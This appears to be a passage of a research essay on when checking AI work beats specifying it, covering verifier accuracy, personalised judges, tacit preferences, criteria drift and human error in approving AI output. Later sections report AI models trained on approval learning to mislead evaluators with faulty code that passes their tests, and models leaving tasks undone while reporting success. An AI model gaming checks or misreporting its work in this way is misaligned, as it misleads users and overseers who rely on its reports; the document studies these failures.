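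They also found that real verifiers can depart far from the formula. In one computer-generated test, a verifier with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved only 0.32 of a perfect verifier's gain. In another experiment, language-model judges of code had a correlation of only about 0.12 but achieved 0.74 of the gain, because they were good at spotting the best attempts even though their scores were poor overall. In every test, verifiers that matched the truth better gained more, so the formula is a reasonable guide to which verifier will gain more, but not to exactly how much. Choosing from more candidates can also make the result worse. With one shallow verifier, the true quality of the chosen program rose until there were about 512 candidates and then fell, and by 2,048 it was only slightly better than a random pick.

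### How well models predict one person's judgement

Several recent studies test whether a model can judge as one particular person would. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, with "neutral" as a third option. Language models then predicted each annotator's verdicts on 60 pairs per task, given zero to eight examples of that person's other verdicts.

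In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries chat with four models without knowing which was which, and then rank them. GPT-4o then played the part of each person and ranked the same conversations, using the person's demographic details and their own descriptions of their values and of how they want AI to behave.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models, which score answers and often stand in for human raters when developers train a language model. They used 2,830 questions from an existing dataset, each with a list of what a particular user wanted from the answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Without seeing the list, the reward model had to pick the answer that followed it.

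| Task | Chance | Accuracy without user information | Accuracy with user information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict an annotator's verdict on harmlessness | 33% | 45% | 48% on average, 58% in the recommended set-up |
| Predict an annotator's verdict on helpfulness | 33% | 50% | 51% on average, 56% in the recommended set-up |
| Pick a user's favourite of four chatbots | 25% | Not reported | 40% |
| Pick the answer that fits a user's criteria | 50% | 72–76% for the best model | Lower with raw history, recovers with inferred criteria |

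The annotators' own examples did carry personal information. Personalised judges did better with a person's own examples than with other annotators' examples, by 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 4.4 for helpfulness. But on average they were not reliably better than a rule that always guesses the person's most frequent answer. Annotators disagreed with the majority view about a fifth of the time. A judge that follows the majority gets all of these cases wrong, while the personalised judges got 36 to 37 percent right. He et al. count this as a sign of real personalisation, but a random guess among three options would get 33 percent right.

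People are not perfectly consistent either, which limits how well any judge could do. Kirk and colleagues' participants also scored each conversation, and they ranked their highest-scoring chatbot first only 68.8 percent of the time. GPT-4o's 40 percent is about a third of the way from chance to that level of consistency. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself instead of reading the user's, it picked the user's favourite only 32 percent of the time.

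GPT-4o was much better at predicting what people liked on average. Its estimates of the four chatbots' overall popularity had a correlation of 0.99 with their actual popularity, although four is a small sample and it swapped the top two. It seems to have matched individual users' preferences largely by predicting the average, as in the example with ρ = 0.4.

The reward models behind the 76 percent result in Ma and colleagues' test had no information about the user. Ma and colleagues attribute the result to overlap between what these users wanted and what people generally want. Differences in the answers' general quality probably helped too. Human raters scored the matching answers at about 4.9 out of 5 for helpfulness and the others at 4.3 to 4.6, so a judge could beat chance by picking the more helpful answer. The top-scoring model, Gemini-3-Flash, had also written the answers, which may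 have given it an advantage.

The models that He and colleagues used, such as GPT-4o, date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models may infer more from the same examples or profile, but they still can't recover a preference that the profile doesn't contain.

### Whether more history closes the gap

So far, adding user history has helped automated judges only a little, and sometimes it has made them worse. Putting the user's past questions directly into the prompt made Ma and colleagues' reward models less accurate. Their accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted. Past questions are only indirect evidence of what the user wants from the current answer, and standard reward models are not trained to make that inference.

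The kind of history also matters. He and colleagues recorded what annotators clicked on and how long they spent on each part of the page, but this information made predictions slightly worse on average. Recordings of people explaining their past choices aloud helped most. With eight such examples, the best recommended judge gained 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. But the explanations took about five times as long to collect as the click data, so the user still has to do some of the work of specifying. The judges did worst on people who often disagreed with the majority, who are the people a personalised judge is supposed to help.

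Giving the history to the producer had mixed results as well. Kirk and colleagues tuned one model on each participant's past ratings and another on everybody's ratings pooled. When participants saw the first reply from each of four models, they chose the individually tuned model 31.8 percent of the time, the pooled one 28.5 percent, a generic one 22.0 percent, and one with a written profile of the user in its prompt 17.7 percent. Most of the individually tuned model's advantage over the generic one therefore came from learning what people in general like. The model with the profile did worse than the generic one largely because its replies were shorter.

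Real conversations are also harder to learn from than synthetic ones. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had a model list facts about 50 real chatbot users from their conversations. The share of facts that human annotators found problems with was 22 percentage points higher for these conversations than for synthetic ones. The model had often treated one request as evidence of a lasting trait, for example by inferring from a single translation that the user was learning French. Annotators said that about 20 percent of the facts should affect the answer to a new prompt, while language models chose 40 to 60 percent.

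Human annotators rated 54.6 percent of the personalised replies written by Zhang and colleagues' models as no better than generic ones. Model judges gave higher ratings than people did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the human ones at only about 0.37. This is partly because people disagree, as the annotators' ratings correlated with each other at only about 0.33. The annotators were also rating replies meant for strangers, so the study can't show how well a judge would match the users' own ratings.

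One of its findings is a particular problem for designs that use similar models as producer and verifier. Some models often opened replies with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", even when the rest of the reply hardly changed. Across five models, the more often a model did this as a writer, the more it tended to reward it as a judge (a correlation of 0.90). Human annotators hardly cared either way. Spohn and colleagues found a similar weakness, which would lead a verifier to approve work for looking personal. They told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about them. A judge gave its replies an average personalisation score of 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary replies.

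Spohn and colleagues did get one method to work on their benchmark. They trained a small classifier on 4,000 simulated users to predict a user's strongest style preference from their past messages, then added the prediction to the model's instructions. For every user who got a worse answer, 1.79 got a better one, compared with one expected by chance. However, real preferences are unlikely to be as regular as those of the simulated users, who each had only one active trait, with the same link between trait and preferred style for everyone in a given run.

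Much longer histories have not solved the problem either. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from more than a million records of social media activity. It covers 200 "users", each with about 30 days of activity across several apps. In one task, the system ranks 16 posts and should put first the one that the user will soon like or otherwise engage with. Jiang and colleagues report that current agents solve only a limited part of the benchmark and that this kind of ranking is especially hard for them. Adding a memory module made some models more likely to bring up personal details where they didn't belong, and others less likely.

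These users are only partly real. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each synthetic user from the pool. GPT-5.5 then wrote their personalities, messages and chatbot conversations. As a result, no real user can say whether an answer was what they wanted. The benchmark's rules for inferring preferences also suggest that a history reveals them slowly. Inferring a long-term preference takes about 20 supporting actions, such as likes, or 100 weaker signs, such as lingering on a post. That much evidence may show that someone likes hiking, but it won't show whether they want a digest or a pitch for their manager.

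Judge models do far better when they have the user's criteria in writing. When Ma and colleagues gave a judge model a list of what each user wanted, its preference between two answers matched the human ratings for 97.5 percent of the pairs. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model that is unlikely to outperform Gemini-3-Flash without the list. The lists cover only the wishes that somebody managed to put into words, so the result doesn't show how a judge would handle the rest.

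## How much of what people want can be stated, and when

A written specification can convey most of a user's intent if only a small part of what people want goes unstated. Otherwise, someone who holds the preference has to look at the work. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how large the unstated part is for seven kinds of writing: coding, mathematics, law, academic peer review, journalism, creative writing and humour. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements of them, and set 42 prediction tasks.

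The study uses judgements that people made for other purposes. In some tasks, a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each text, as maintainers of a software project do when they decide whether to merge a proposed change. In others, editors or juries picked a few winners from a large pool. The rest use the judgement of a crowd, such as upvotes on a joke or citations of a paper.

### The two gaps

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three models to predict which texts people had favoured:

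1. The verifiable model uses only programs. One program for stories looks for a plot by measuring the story's length, its paragraphs, and whether words ending in "-ed" and "-ing" stay frequent after the opening third.
2. The articulated model adds written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. A language model scores each text on each criterion.
3. The full model learns from the texts and the judgements directly, so it can pick up patterns that nobody has described.

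The verifiability gap is what the written criteria add to the programs. The articulability gap is what the full model adds to both.

A model's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen text that people did not favour. Guessing scores 0.5. For upvotes on stories in WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, the programs scored 0.609, the articulated model 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The full model therefore beat guessing by 0.292 and the articulated model by 0.165, so programs and written criteria together capture

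0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57 percent

of the preference that the full model can predict. The other 43 percent is the articulability gap. Programs alone capture 37 percent, so the verifiability gap is about a fifth.

Spangher and colleagues call this predictable part the shared preference, but it includes only what one fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters, could learn from the available data. In their tests, the full model kept improving with more data, and the written criteria did not fully match its gains. The 57 percent is therefore probably a little too high.

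### Allowing for criteria that nobody has found

An articulability gap might only mean that the researchers had not looked hard enough for criteria. They ran four automatic discovery methods and drew on 53,413 criteria from rubrics, professional guides and community rules. For many of the tasks, they also had language models repeatedly examine texts that the current criteria had misjudged and propose new criteria.

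To estimate what further rounds would add, they used capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If most of the animals in a new catch already carry a tag, there can't be many untagged ones left. Here the animals are criteria. If the last round raised the score by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the estimated value of the missing criteria is

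G × μ/(1 − μ).

For example, if a round raised the score by 0.01 and 40 percent of its proposals were new, about 0.007 more would be left to find. The formula assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first, so the estimate could miss a rare but very important criterion. When Spangher and colleagues tested the formula at 30 earlier points in their searches, the later gains never exceeded the estimate.

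For story upvotes, the search had almost stopped finding criteria that improved the score. Eight criteria gave a score of 0.607, 144 gave 0.665, and the curve levels off at about 0.668. Such a preference also takes a lot of work to write down. Eight criteria capture 37 percent of the shared preference, and another 136 add only 20 percentage points.

Other gaps are less certain. For the BBC's most-read articles, the gap in scores is 0.045, but the estimated value of missing criteria is 0.065, so searching for more criteria could close the gap. The same might be true of two of the three peer-review tasks, where further criteria could narrow the gap, according to the study.

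The full model can also score well for bad reasons, such as learning that posts do better at a certain time of day. When Spangher and colleagues removed the influence of 70 such features, the full model's score for story upvotes fell from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above 0.668. But on ten of the thirteen tasks they checked this way, the full model fell to the articulated model's level or below. They consider the check too harsh because a longer story may also be better, so removing the influence of length can also remove the influence of quality. That is a fair defence, but story upvotes is still the only task that clearly passes both checks.

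### Results by domain

The table shows how much of the shared preference is captured by programs and written criteria together. The figures come from the study's scores for the 28 tasks that had all the necessary models.

| Domain | Tasks | Median share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 | 92% | 72–100% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 91% | 74–95% |
| Journalism | 4 | 88% | 68–95% |
| Law | 2 | 86% | 85–88% |
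| Humour | 5 | 85% | 68–96% |
| Creative writing | 5 | 66% | 27–100% |
| Peer review | 3 | 61% | 58–64% |

Spangher and colleagues summarise this as at least 85 percent for code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61 to 85 percent for humour, creative writing and peer review. They also describe humour as highly articulable, which is consistent with its median of 85 percent, right at the boundary between the two groups. Humour stands out because programs alone capture only 30 percent of the shared preference. Among the strongest criteria was whether a joke sets up one reading and then flips it. A language model can judge this, but it is hard to write a program that does.

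How much of what people want can be stated sometimes varies more within a domain than between domains. In coding, written criteria and programs capture 92 percent of the preference behind votes on Stack Overflow answers, but only 72 percent of the preference behind maintainers' decisions to merge a change.

The lowest figure, 27 percent, comes from predicting which posts moderators removed from four forums for longer writing. The forums have different rules, but the articulated model had to use one set of criteria for all four. It scored 0.606 on the four together, while a model built for one forum, r/books, scored 0.837. A standard can therefore seem impossible to state when it is several groups' standards mixed together. This does not explain the gaps in general, because they remained when Spangher and colleagues built separate models for the subfields in eight tasks.

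Choices by editors and juries were the easiest to put into words, and crowd votes were the hardest. Choices also tended to be harder to put into words when more people were behind each decision (a correlation of 0.46). But editors and juries often have to defend their choices, which favours reasons they can state, while someone who wants a letter to sound right doesn't have to justify that to anyone. A single user's preference may therefore be no easier to state than a crowd's.

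Two annotators also examined texts that the full model rated much higher than the articulated model did. They could often name what these texts had in common, such as clear writing, a twist at the end or a new idea. But naming these qualities closed very little of the gap, at most 0.025. It is easy to add "has a twist" to a rubric, but a grader would still have to judge which twists are good.

### Why shared preference is not one user's intent

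The study splits preference into what programs can check, what written criteria add, what the full model adds, and a remainder labelled "noise & personal preference". That remainder combines random error with anything that one person wants and others don't, so the study does not measure what an individual user leaves unsaid.

A lecturer might want to avoid proofs by contradiction because their students find them confusing. The lecturer can state this preference in one sentence, but the study treats it as noise if voters on a mathematics site don't share it. It would treat a dislike of a proof's tone that the lecturer can't explain the same way. The 91 percent figure for mathematics doesn't measure how common either kind of preference is.

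The study also uses "articulable" more broadly than people usually do. Language models could draw on thousands of judged examples and the bank of existing criteria, while a user writing a brief has only what they can think of in half an hour. But no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and someone who knows the field well might capture things the automatic search missed, so the percentages are neither a minimum nor a maximum for what a person can write down.

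These results are still useful for deciding when to trust a rubric meant to reflect general taste. In 13 of the 16 tasks with natural groups to choose from, such as several answers to one question, the full model's top choice matched people's actual choice more often than the articulated model's did. When the two models disagreed, the full model was right 1.5 times as often as the articulated model for stories and 4.4 times as often for citations of papers.

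Spangher and colleagues also used the models to rank AI-generated texts. For one prompt about a necromancer, the articulated model's top-ranked text was a scene between a master and an apprentice that met every criterion for escalation and payoff. The full model's was a first-person account with a distinctive voice, and each model ranked the other's top text around tenth out of 22. Nobody recorded which story readers liked better, but the result fits Motwani and colleagues' finding that a fixed rubric is a limited guide to better fiction.

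### Patches that pass the tests and still get rejected

The verifiability gap matters in software, where many systems use automated tests as the verifier. In Spangher and colleagues' data, test results scored only about 0.55 at predicting whether maintainers merged a change. This is weak evidence on its own, because the data included test results for fewer than 4 percent of the changes, and maintainers also reject working code that doesn't fit their priorities.

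METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared tests with human review more directly in *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from open-source projects. The model's patches passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time, but METR judged that none of them was ready to merge. Common problems were missing tests and documentation, formatting errors and poor code quality.

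In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. That estimate adjusts for their rejection of some human-written patches that the projects had accepted. They rejected AI-written patches for reasons including poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after review.

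A verifier that relied on these tests would therefore wrongly accept many patches, because the tests only partly specify what maintainers want. But many of the missing requirements are easy to state. A project can write its formatting and documentation rules in a style guide once and apply them to thousands of patches, so the effort of specifying them (S) is tiny per patch. Tacit preferences may explain some of the rejections, but most of the faults METR lists can be explained without them.

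### Criteria that change during grading

Votes and merge decisions show what people thought after seeing the work, but not whether anyone could have written the criteria beforehand. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people try to write criteria and grade outputs in the same session.

Their tool, EvalGen, helps developers build automatic graders for a language model's outputs. It works as follows:

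1. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, delete or add to.
2. For each criterion, the model writes several candidate graders, either as code or as instructions for another model.
3. Meanwhile, the user marks sample outputs as good or bad.
4. EvalGen keeps the grader for each criterion that best matches the user's marks.

Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes to evaluate a model that picked out well-known people and things from 100 tweets and wrote a sentence about each. The model had instructions not to pick out hashtags.

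Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, and they needed to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues called the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, although EvalGen made them start a new round to do so. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns.

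Hashtags caused a different problem, because it was unclear whether the model could list Nike if a tweet contained "#Nike". One participant hadn't considered this until seeing the outputs, and remarked, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Of two other participants, one did not want Nike listed at all, and the other wanted it listed without the hashtag symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which only checked for the symbol, so it worked for the second but not the first. The words "no hashtags" could mean either preference, much as "remove duplicates" is ambiguous in Lahiri's example.

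These results count against Nowicki and Bhat's claim that people could write most of their review comments before the agent starts, but they don't refute it. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that EvalGen's suggested criteria reflected what they wanted, and most of them had asked for suggestions before grading anything. Evidently they had much of their standard from the start and only needed help putting it into words. But one participant who graded first found rules that were not in the model's instructions, and another, who had started with the criteria, thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

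The study was small, and most participants kept the task the researchers gave them. Some of the drift may therefore have come from people working out what an unfamiliar task required. Someone who had written their own request would already know more about what it required.

A more serious doubt is whether grading reveals what people want or just makes them adapt their criteria to the outputs they happen to see. Suppose 60 of 100 outputs contain only proper nouns and another 25 contain mostly proper nouns. If participants relax the criterion from "all" to "most", the pass rate rises from 60 to 85 percent, although the model hasn't improved. With a better model, they might have kept the stricter criterion.

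Shankar and colleagues doubt that another hour or two of grading would have settled the participants' criteria, because participants were adapting them to the model's behaviour. They compare this to teachers changing a marking scheme as they discover common mistakes, and to courts developing their standards as new cases arrive.

An experiment could help separate discovery from adaptation by giving two groups the same request and having each group grade outputs from a different model. If both groups settled on similar criteria, that would suggest they were discovering what they had wanted all along. Looser criteria in the group with the weaker model would point to adaptation. The EvalGen study did not make this comparison.

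Drift also makes earlier judgements less reliable as evidence of what the user wants now. One participant twice marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with previous grades. A verifier tuned to those grades would learn a standard the participant no longer held.

### Inferring criteria from corrections

If people need to see work before they can write criteria, they could start by correcting an example. *ValiAssist* (Tang, Abulikemu and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for programming instructors who review AI-generated feedback before students see it. When an instructor edits one message, the system infers a rule that could apply to others.

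For example, an instructor might add an invitation to office hours to the feedback on a badly broken program. ValiAssist could then propose a rule that adds an invitation whenever the code has severe issues and the feedback doesn't mention office hours. The instructor can change the rule, see which other messages it matches and decide whether to accept the resulting edits.

An edit shows what to change but not which other cases need the same change, so the hard part of inferring a rule from an edit is working out when the rule should apply. Tang and colleagues tested this on 240 cases, using edits by two annotators who also described their intent in writing. The researchers compared these descriptions with rules inferred from a single edit.

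| | Inferred from one edit | Written description |
|---|---|---|
| Messages needing the change that it flagged | 69% | 99% |
| Flagged messages that really needed the change | 72% | 61% |
| Overall accuracy | 68% | 65% |

The written descriptions caught almost all the messages that needed changing, but they also flagged many that were fine. The inferred rules raised fewer false alarms but missed nearly a third of the messages that needed changing. One example was about as informative as a written description, but neither was enough to get the rule right.

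Tang and colleagues then had 16 instructors use both ValiAssist and a version in which they wrote criteria in plain language. The finished feedback met 91 percent of the instructors' own criteria with ValiAssist and 57 percent with the plain-language version. When instructors had to repair faulty criteria, the repaired criteria were correct on 77 percent of test cases with ValiAssist and 32 percent with the plain-language version.

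Instructors also edited their criteria more often while reviewing with ValiAssist, an average of 2.75 times each compared with 0.44. They would apply a rule to other messages, notice where it went wrong, change it and run it again. Tang and colleagues call this progressive specification, in which the instructor starts with a first correction and refines the rule after seeing what it does. This makes S and V hard to separate, because instructors are also working out the specification as they check.

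ValiAssist differed from the other version in how instructors created criteria, but it also expressed those criteria as structured rules instead of plain sentences. The better repairs may be due more to that structure, which 13 of the 16 instructors praised, than to starting from corrections. Instructors could also revise their criteria as they worked, so the 91 percent doesn't show that the feedback met their original standard.

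Eleven instructors preferred demonstrating what they wanted to describing it, but five preferred describing it, at least when first creating criteria. In an earlier study by the same researchers, instructors with more experience of giving feedback were less likely to start with a demonstration, because they could often state a rule directly. This suggests that people who have already seen a lot of similar work can specify more in advance. For example, an instructor marking the same exercise for the fifth year may have much less left to discover about what they want than someone commissioning their first website.

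### When giving reasons changes the preference

A well-known psychology experiment suggests that turning judgements into explicit criteria can distort those judgements. EvalGen and ValiAssist both ask people to do this, and assume that it causes no distortion. In the experiment, reported in *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts for *Consumer Reports* magazine had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Some students listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it, while the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

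The ratings of students who had not given reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with only 0.11 for students who had. Wilson and Schooler argue that people list reasons that are easy to think of and put into words, even if those reasons had little to do with their first reaction, and then change their rating to fit the list. For example, a student might mark a jam down for being lumpy because lumpiness is easier to describe than what they enjoyed about the taste.

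A rubric could have the same effect on a user. Three EvalGen participants found it difficult to keep all their criteria in mind and wanted to grade each one separately. Separate grades would be easier to interpret, but they could give too much weight to whatever is easiest to name. An overall verdict given before any reasons would be a useful comparison.

The jam experiment shows that asking people for reasons can change their judgments, so a specification written to record a preference may partly create it. It doesn't show that people who give reasons are wrong about what they like. The students were not trying to agree with the experts, and somebody who prefers the 44th-ranked jam may just have unusual taste. The effect is likely to be weaker for requirements that people already think about in words, such as a date format or a budget limit.

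### What approval means when the standard has moved

Let θ₀ be the user's preferences when they make the request, and θ₁ their preferences after looking at some of the work. If seeing the work helps form their preferences, then part of θ₁ doesn't exist when the user writes the specification S, and no amount of time spent on S will capture it. For that part, checking is easier than specifying in advance. But the user's approval shows only that the work satisfies θ₁, and the work may still fail to satisfy θ₀.

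This matters most if someone else relies on the approval. Suppose a manager asks an employee for a report comparing five suppliers, and the employee has an AI system write it. The report covers only three, but its attractive layout leads the employee to feel that three is enough. The employee sincerely approves the report, but the manager still needs information on all five.

One reply is that the later standard may be better informed. The participant who hadn't thought about "#Nike" had no earlier view for the output to violate. Intent includes what the user has not yet thought about, so answering a new question like this is part of finding out what they want. Similarly, a teacher who sees an unexpected mistake and adds it to the marking scheme has improved the scheme.

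The reply is less convincing when someone drops a requirement they had stated. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realised that the strict rule excluded useful outputs, or they may have lowered their expectations to suit a mediocre model. Showing a user two outputs that are otherwise alike, one that meets the original requirement and one that meets only the relaxed version, could help to tell which. If they clearly prefer the first, they still want what they originally asked for and were settling for less. If they don't care, the requirement probably mattered less than they had thought.

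To make that comparison, the system has to keep the original request and detect when a later judgement contradicts it. ValiAssist does something similar with its rules. If an instructor has a rule to remove code examples and then tries to accept a new rule that replaces them with pseudocode, ValiAssist points out the earlier rule and asks which to keep. The instructor can still change their mind, but they do so knowingly.

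## What people miss when they judge finished AI work

An instructor who drops a rule after ValiAssist points out the conflict knows about the conflict, but people also approve work without noticing that it differs from what they want. How often they do this affects whether checking takes less effort than specifying.

### Qualities seen at once, in use, or never

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson divided goods into search goods, whose quality a buyer can inspect before paying, and experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality is hard to judge even after use. *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026) gives medicines and car repairs as examples. Buyers never learn the quality of some credence goods, and *Contesting fake news* (2025) models markets for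 such goods.

AI-generated work can fall into any of these classes. A birthday invitation is mostly a search good, because the user can see at a glance whether they like the drawing and whether the date is right. A spreadsheet for tracking household spending is an experience good. It may look fine on the first day, but the user discovers only after a month of entering receipts that they want to split one receipt between two categories. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts datasets in the same class, because their quality depends on how the buyer uses them and the file alone does not show whether the entries are accurate. A one-page summary of a report that the user will never read is a credence good. If it leaves out a finding they would have cared about, they may never learn that it existed.

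Five minutes is enough to properly check the invitation, but checking the spreadsheet takes a month, so a checking time (V) of five minutes is wrong for it. A user who approves the summary has checked only what is on the page, not what was left out. Adding the instruction "include every cost the report mentions" helps only if someone who has read the report then compares the summary with it.

Extra information can move a quality from one class to another. *Trademark Search* notes that labels can turn a credence quality into one that buyers can inspect. TiCoder's tests do something similar for code. They show in seconds how a program handles a case that the user might otherwise have encountered months later.

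### What a missed fault does to the comparison

The rule V/p < S assumed error-free checking. If the user accepts every right attempt but also accepts a wrong one with chance f (the m of the earlier refrigerator calculation), accepted work is right with chance

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Share of attempts that are right (p) | f = 0.1 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 98% | 93% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 77% | 67% |
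| 0.2 | 71% | 45% | 33% |

A user who fails to catch three in ten of the wrong attempts does fairly well when half of all attempts are right, but when only one in five is right, most of the attempts they approve are wrong.

To count the cost of those mistakes, let L be the time it takes to put right one that the user accepted and discovered later. Each attempt costs V to check and carries a chance (1 − p)f of that loss, and the user looks at 1/(p + (1 − p)f) attempts on average. Checking therefore costs

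(V + (1 − p)fL) / (p + (1 − p)f).

In the earlier example, with perfect checking and p = 0.5, going straight to the attempts took 10 minutes. Specifying first raised p to 0.9 but took about 36 minutes in total. If the user instead approves 30 percent of bad attempts on both routes (f = 0.3), skipping the specification leads to an approval in less than 8 minutes, but 23 percent of those approvals are mistakes. Specifying first then saves time overall once a missed mistake sets the user back more than about 140 minutes. If p without the specification is only 0.2, that threshold falls to about 47 minutes.

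These thresholds make specifying look better than it is in one respect. Users often would not have mentioned the faults they fail to notice, as with Wentworth's desk. In those cases, the specification does not raise p to anything like 0.9.

### How well programmers judge a formal statement

In Lahiri's programme, people approve short formal statements instead of reading all the code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how well people do this. They showed a series of short functions to 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each function came with a description and a postcondition written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. Participants assumed that the code was right and judged whether the postcondition described it correctly. A postcondition was incorrect if it would reject some correct output.

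Participants recognised 74 percent of the correct postconditions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, so f was 0.51. They also rejected 26 percent of the correct ones, which the formula above leaves out. If a is the chance of accepting something right, approval multiplies the odds that it is right by a/f, which here is 0.74/0.51, or about 1.45. If half of all postconditions are correct, approval raises the chance that a given one is correct from 50 to 59 percent. If one in five is correct, it raises the chance from 20 to 27 percent. These are very small gains for about a minute and three-quarters of a programmer's time.

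Participants did not realize they were doing badly. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Neither experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. Those who caught an incorrect postcondition spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who approved it spent 97.

Participants' accuracy on correct and incorrect postconditions differed most for the function that finds the elements two lists share, which Lahiri also used as an example. The faulty postcondition would reject [1] as the answer for [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], because it kept both 1s from the first list. Only 10 percent of participants noticed the fault, while 92 percent recognised the correct version. Trying that one pair of lists would have revealed the problem. TiCoder's users, who judged particular inputs and outputs, evaluated code correctly 84 percent of the time. The tasks differed,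 so the comparison is rough, but it supports Prasad and colleagues' suspicion that people approve abstract statements too easily and judge concrete examples better.

### Faults that trip no alarm

Kaufman and Murali's participants knew their job was to judge, whereas people who use a coding agent are trying to get something done. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes code with a defect that failed the automatic checks, and sometimes code with a silent defect that passed them. Participants readily spotted the faulty code when a check failed, but they often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had.

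Interviews with 12 other regular users of AI suggest how this comes about. One had examined a system's work closely at first and stopped once it seemed reliable. Another became cautious again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. Much of this is sensible, because careful checking wastes time when p is high and the stakes are low, and several interviewees said they skipped it on purpose. But the habit of skipping checks carries over to the occasional attempt that is wrong.

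When AI work departs from what a user wanted but didn't state, the defect is nearly always silent. No test fails when a program sorts names by surname and the user wanted them sorted by seniority. Yet Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers who struggle to review agents' code sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. In METR's study, the project maintainers, who knew what they wanted, rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

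The value of f for misread intent in ordinary use would be useful to know, but it is hard to get from field data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyses 20,574 real sessions and separates cases where the agent disobeyed an instruction from cases where it misjudged what the developer meant. It counts a case only if the developer objected or corrected the agent in the conversation, so it omits misreadings that the developer silently fixed and those that nobody noticed, which are the ones needed to calculate f.

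A finding in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) shows the same difficulty. People who had experienced a given kind of agent failure rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible. Such failures may be easier to spot than people expect, but anyone who had the failure and never spotted it would have put themselves in the second group.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from PICK's control group, in which 32 of 50 people (64 percent) accepted one of four date patterns when all four were wrong. The rate would probably have been lower if they had seen only one pattern.

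### Training on approval

The value of f depends on the checker, but also on how developers train the producer, as Leike feared. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of this training on two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run the code.

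The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong work before and after training that rewarded the models for what people tend to approve.

| Task and source of reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 30% | 48% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. If one program in five is correct and evaluators approve every correct one, the change in the last row cuts the share of approved programs that are correct from 46 to 34 percent.

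In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing simple tests. After this training, the model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas before it they typically failed the first. The code also became harder to read. Evaluators spent slightly longer on it (558 seconds, up from 540) but made more mistakes.

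The study used models with about 7 billion parameters and tight time limits, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. In a control that matters more for intent, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for answers that were actually correct, and the models' wrong answers then misled people far less often. Developers have no set of correct answers for a user's unstated preferences, so for that part of the work they have to train mostly on approval.

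### Work presented as finished

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes what looks like the same problem in much stronger models. Its author gave Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 large tasks that no program could easily check. The models often left parts undone and reported success. They tended to skip tricky parts whose absence would not be obvious right away.

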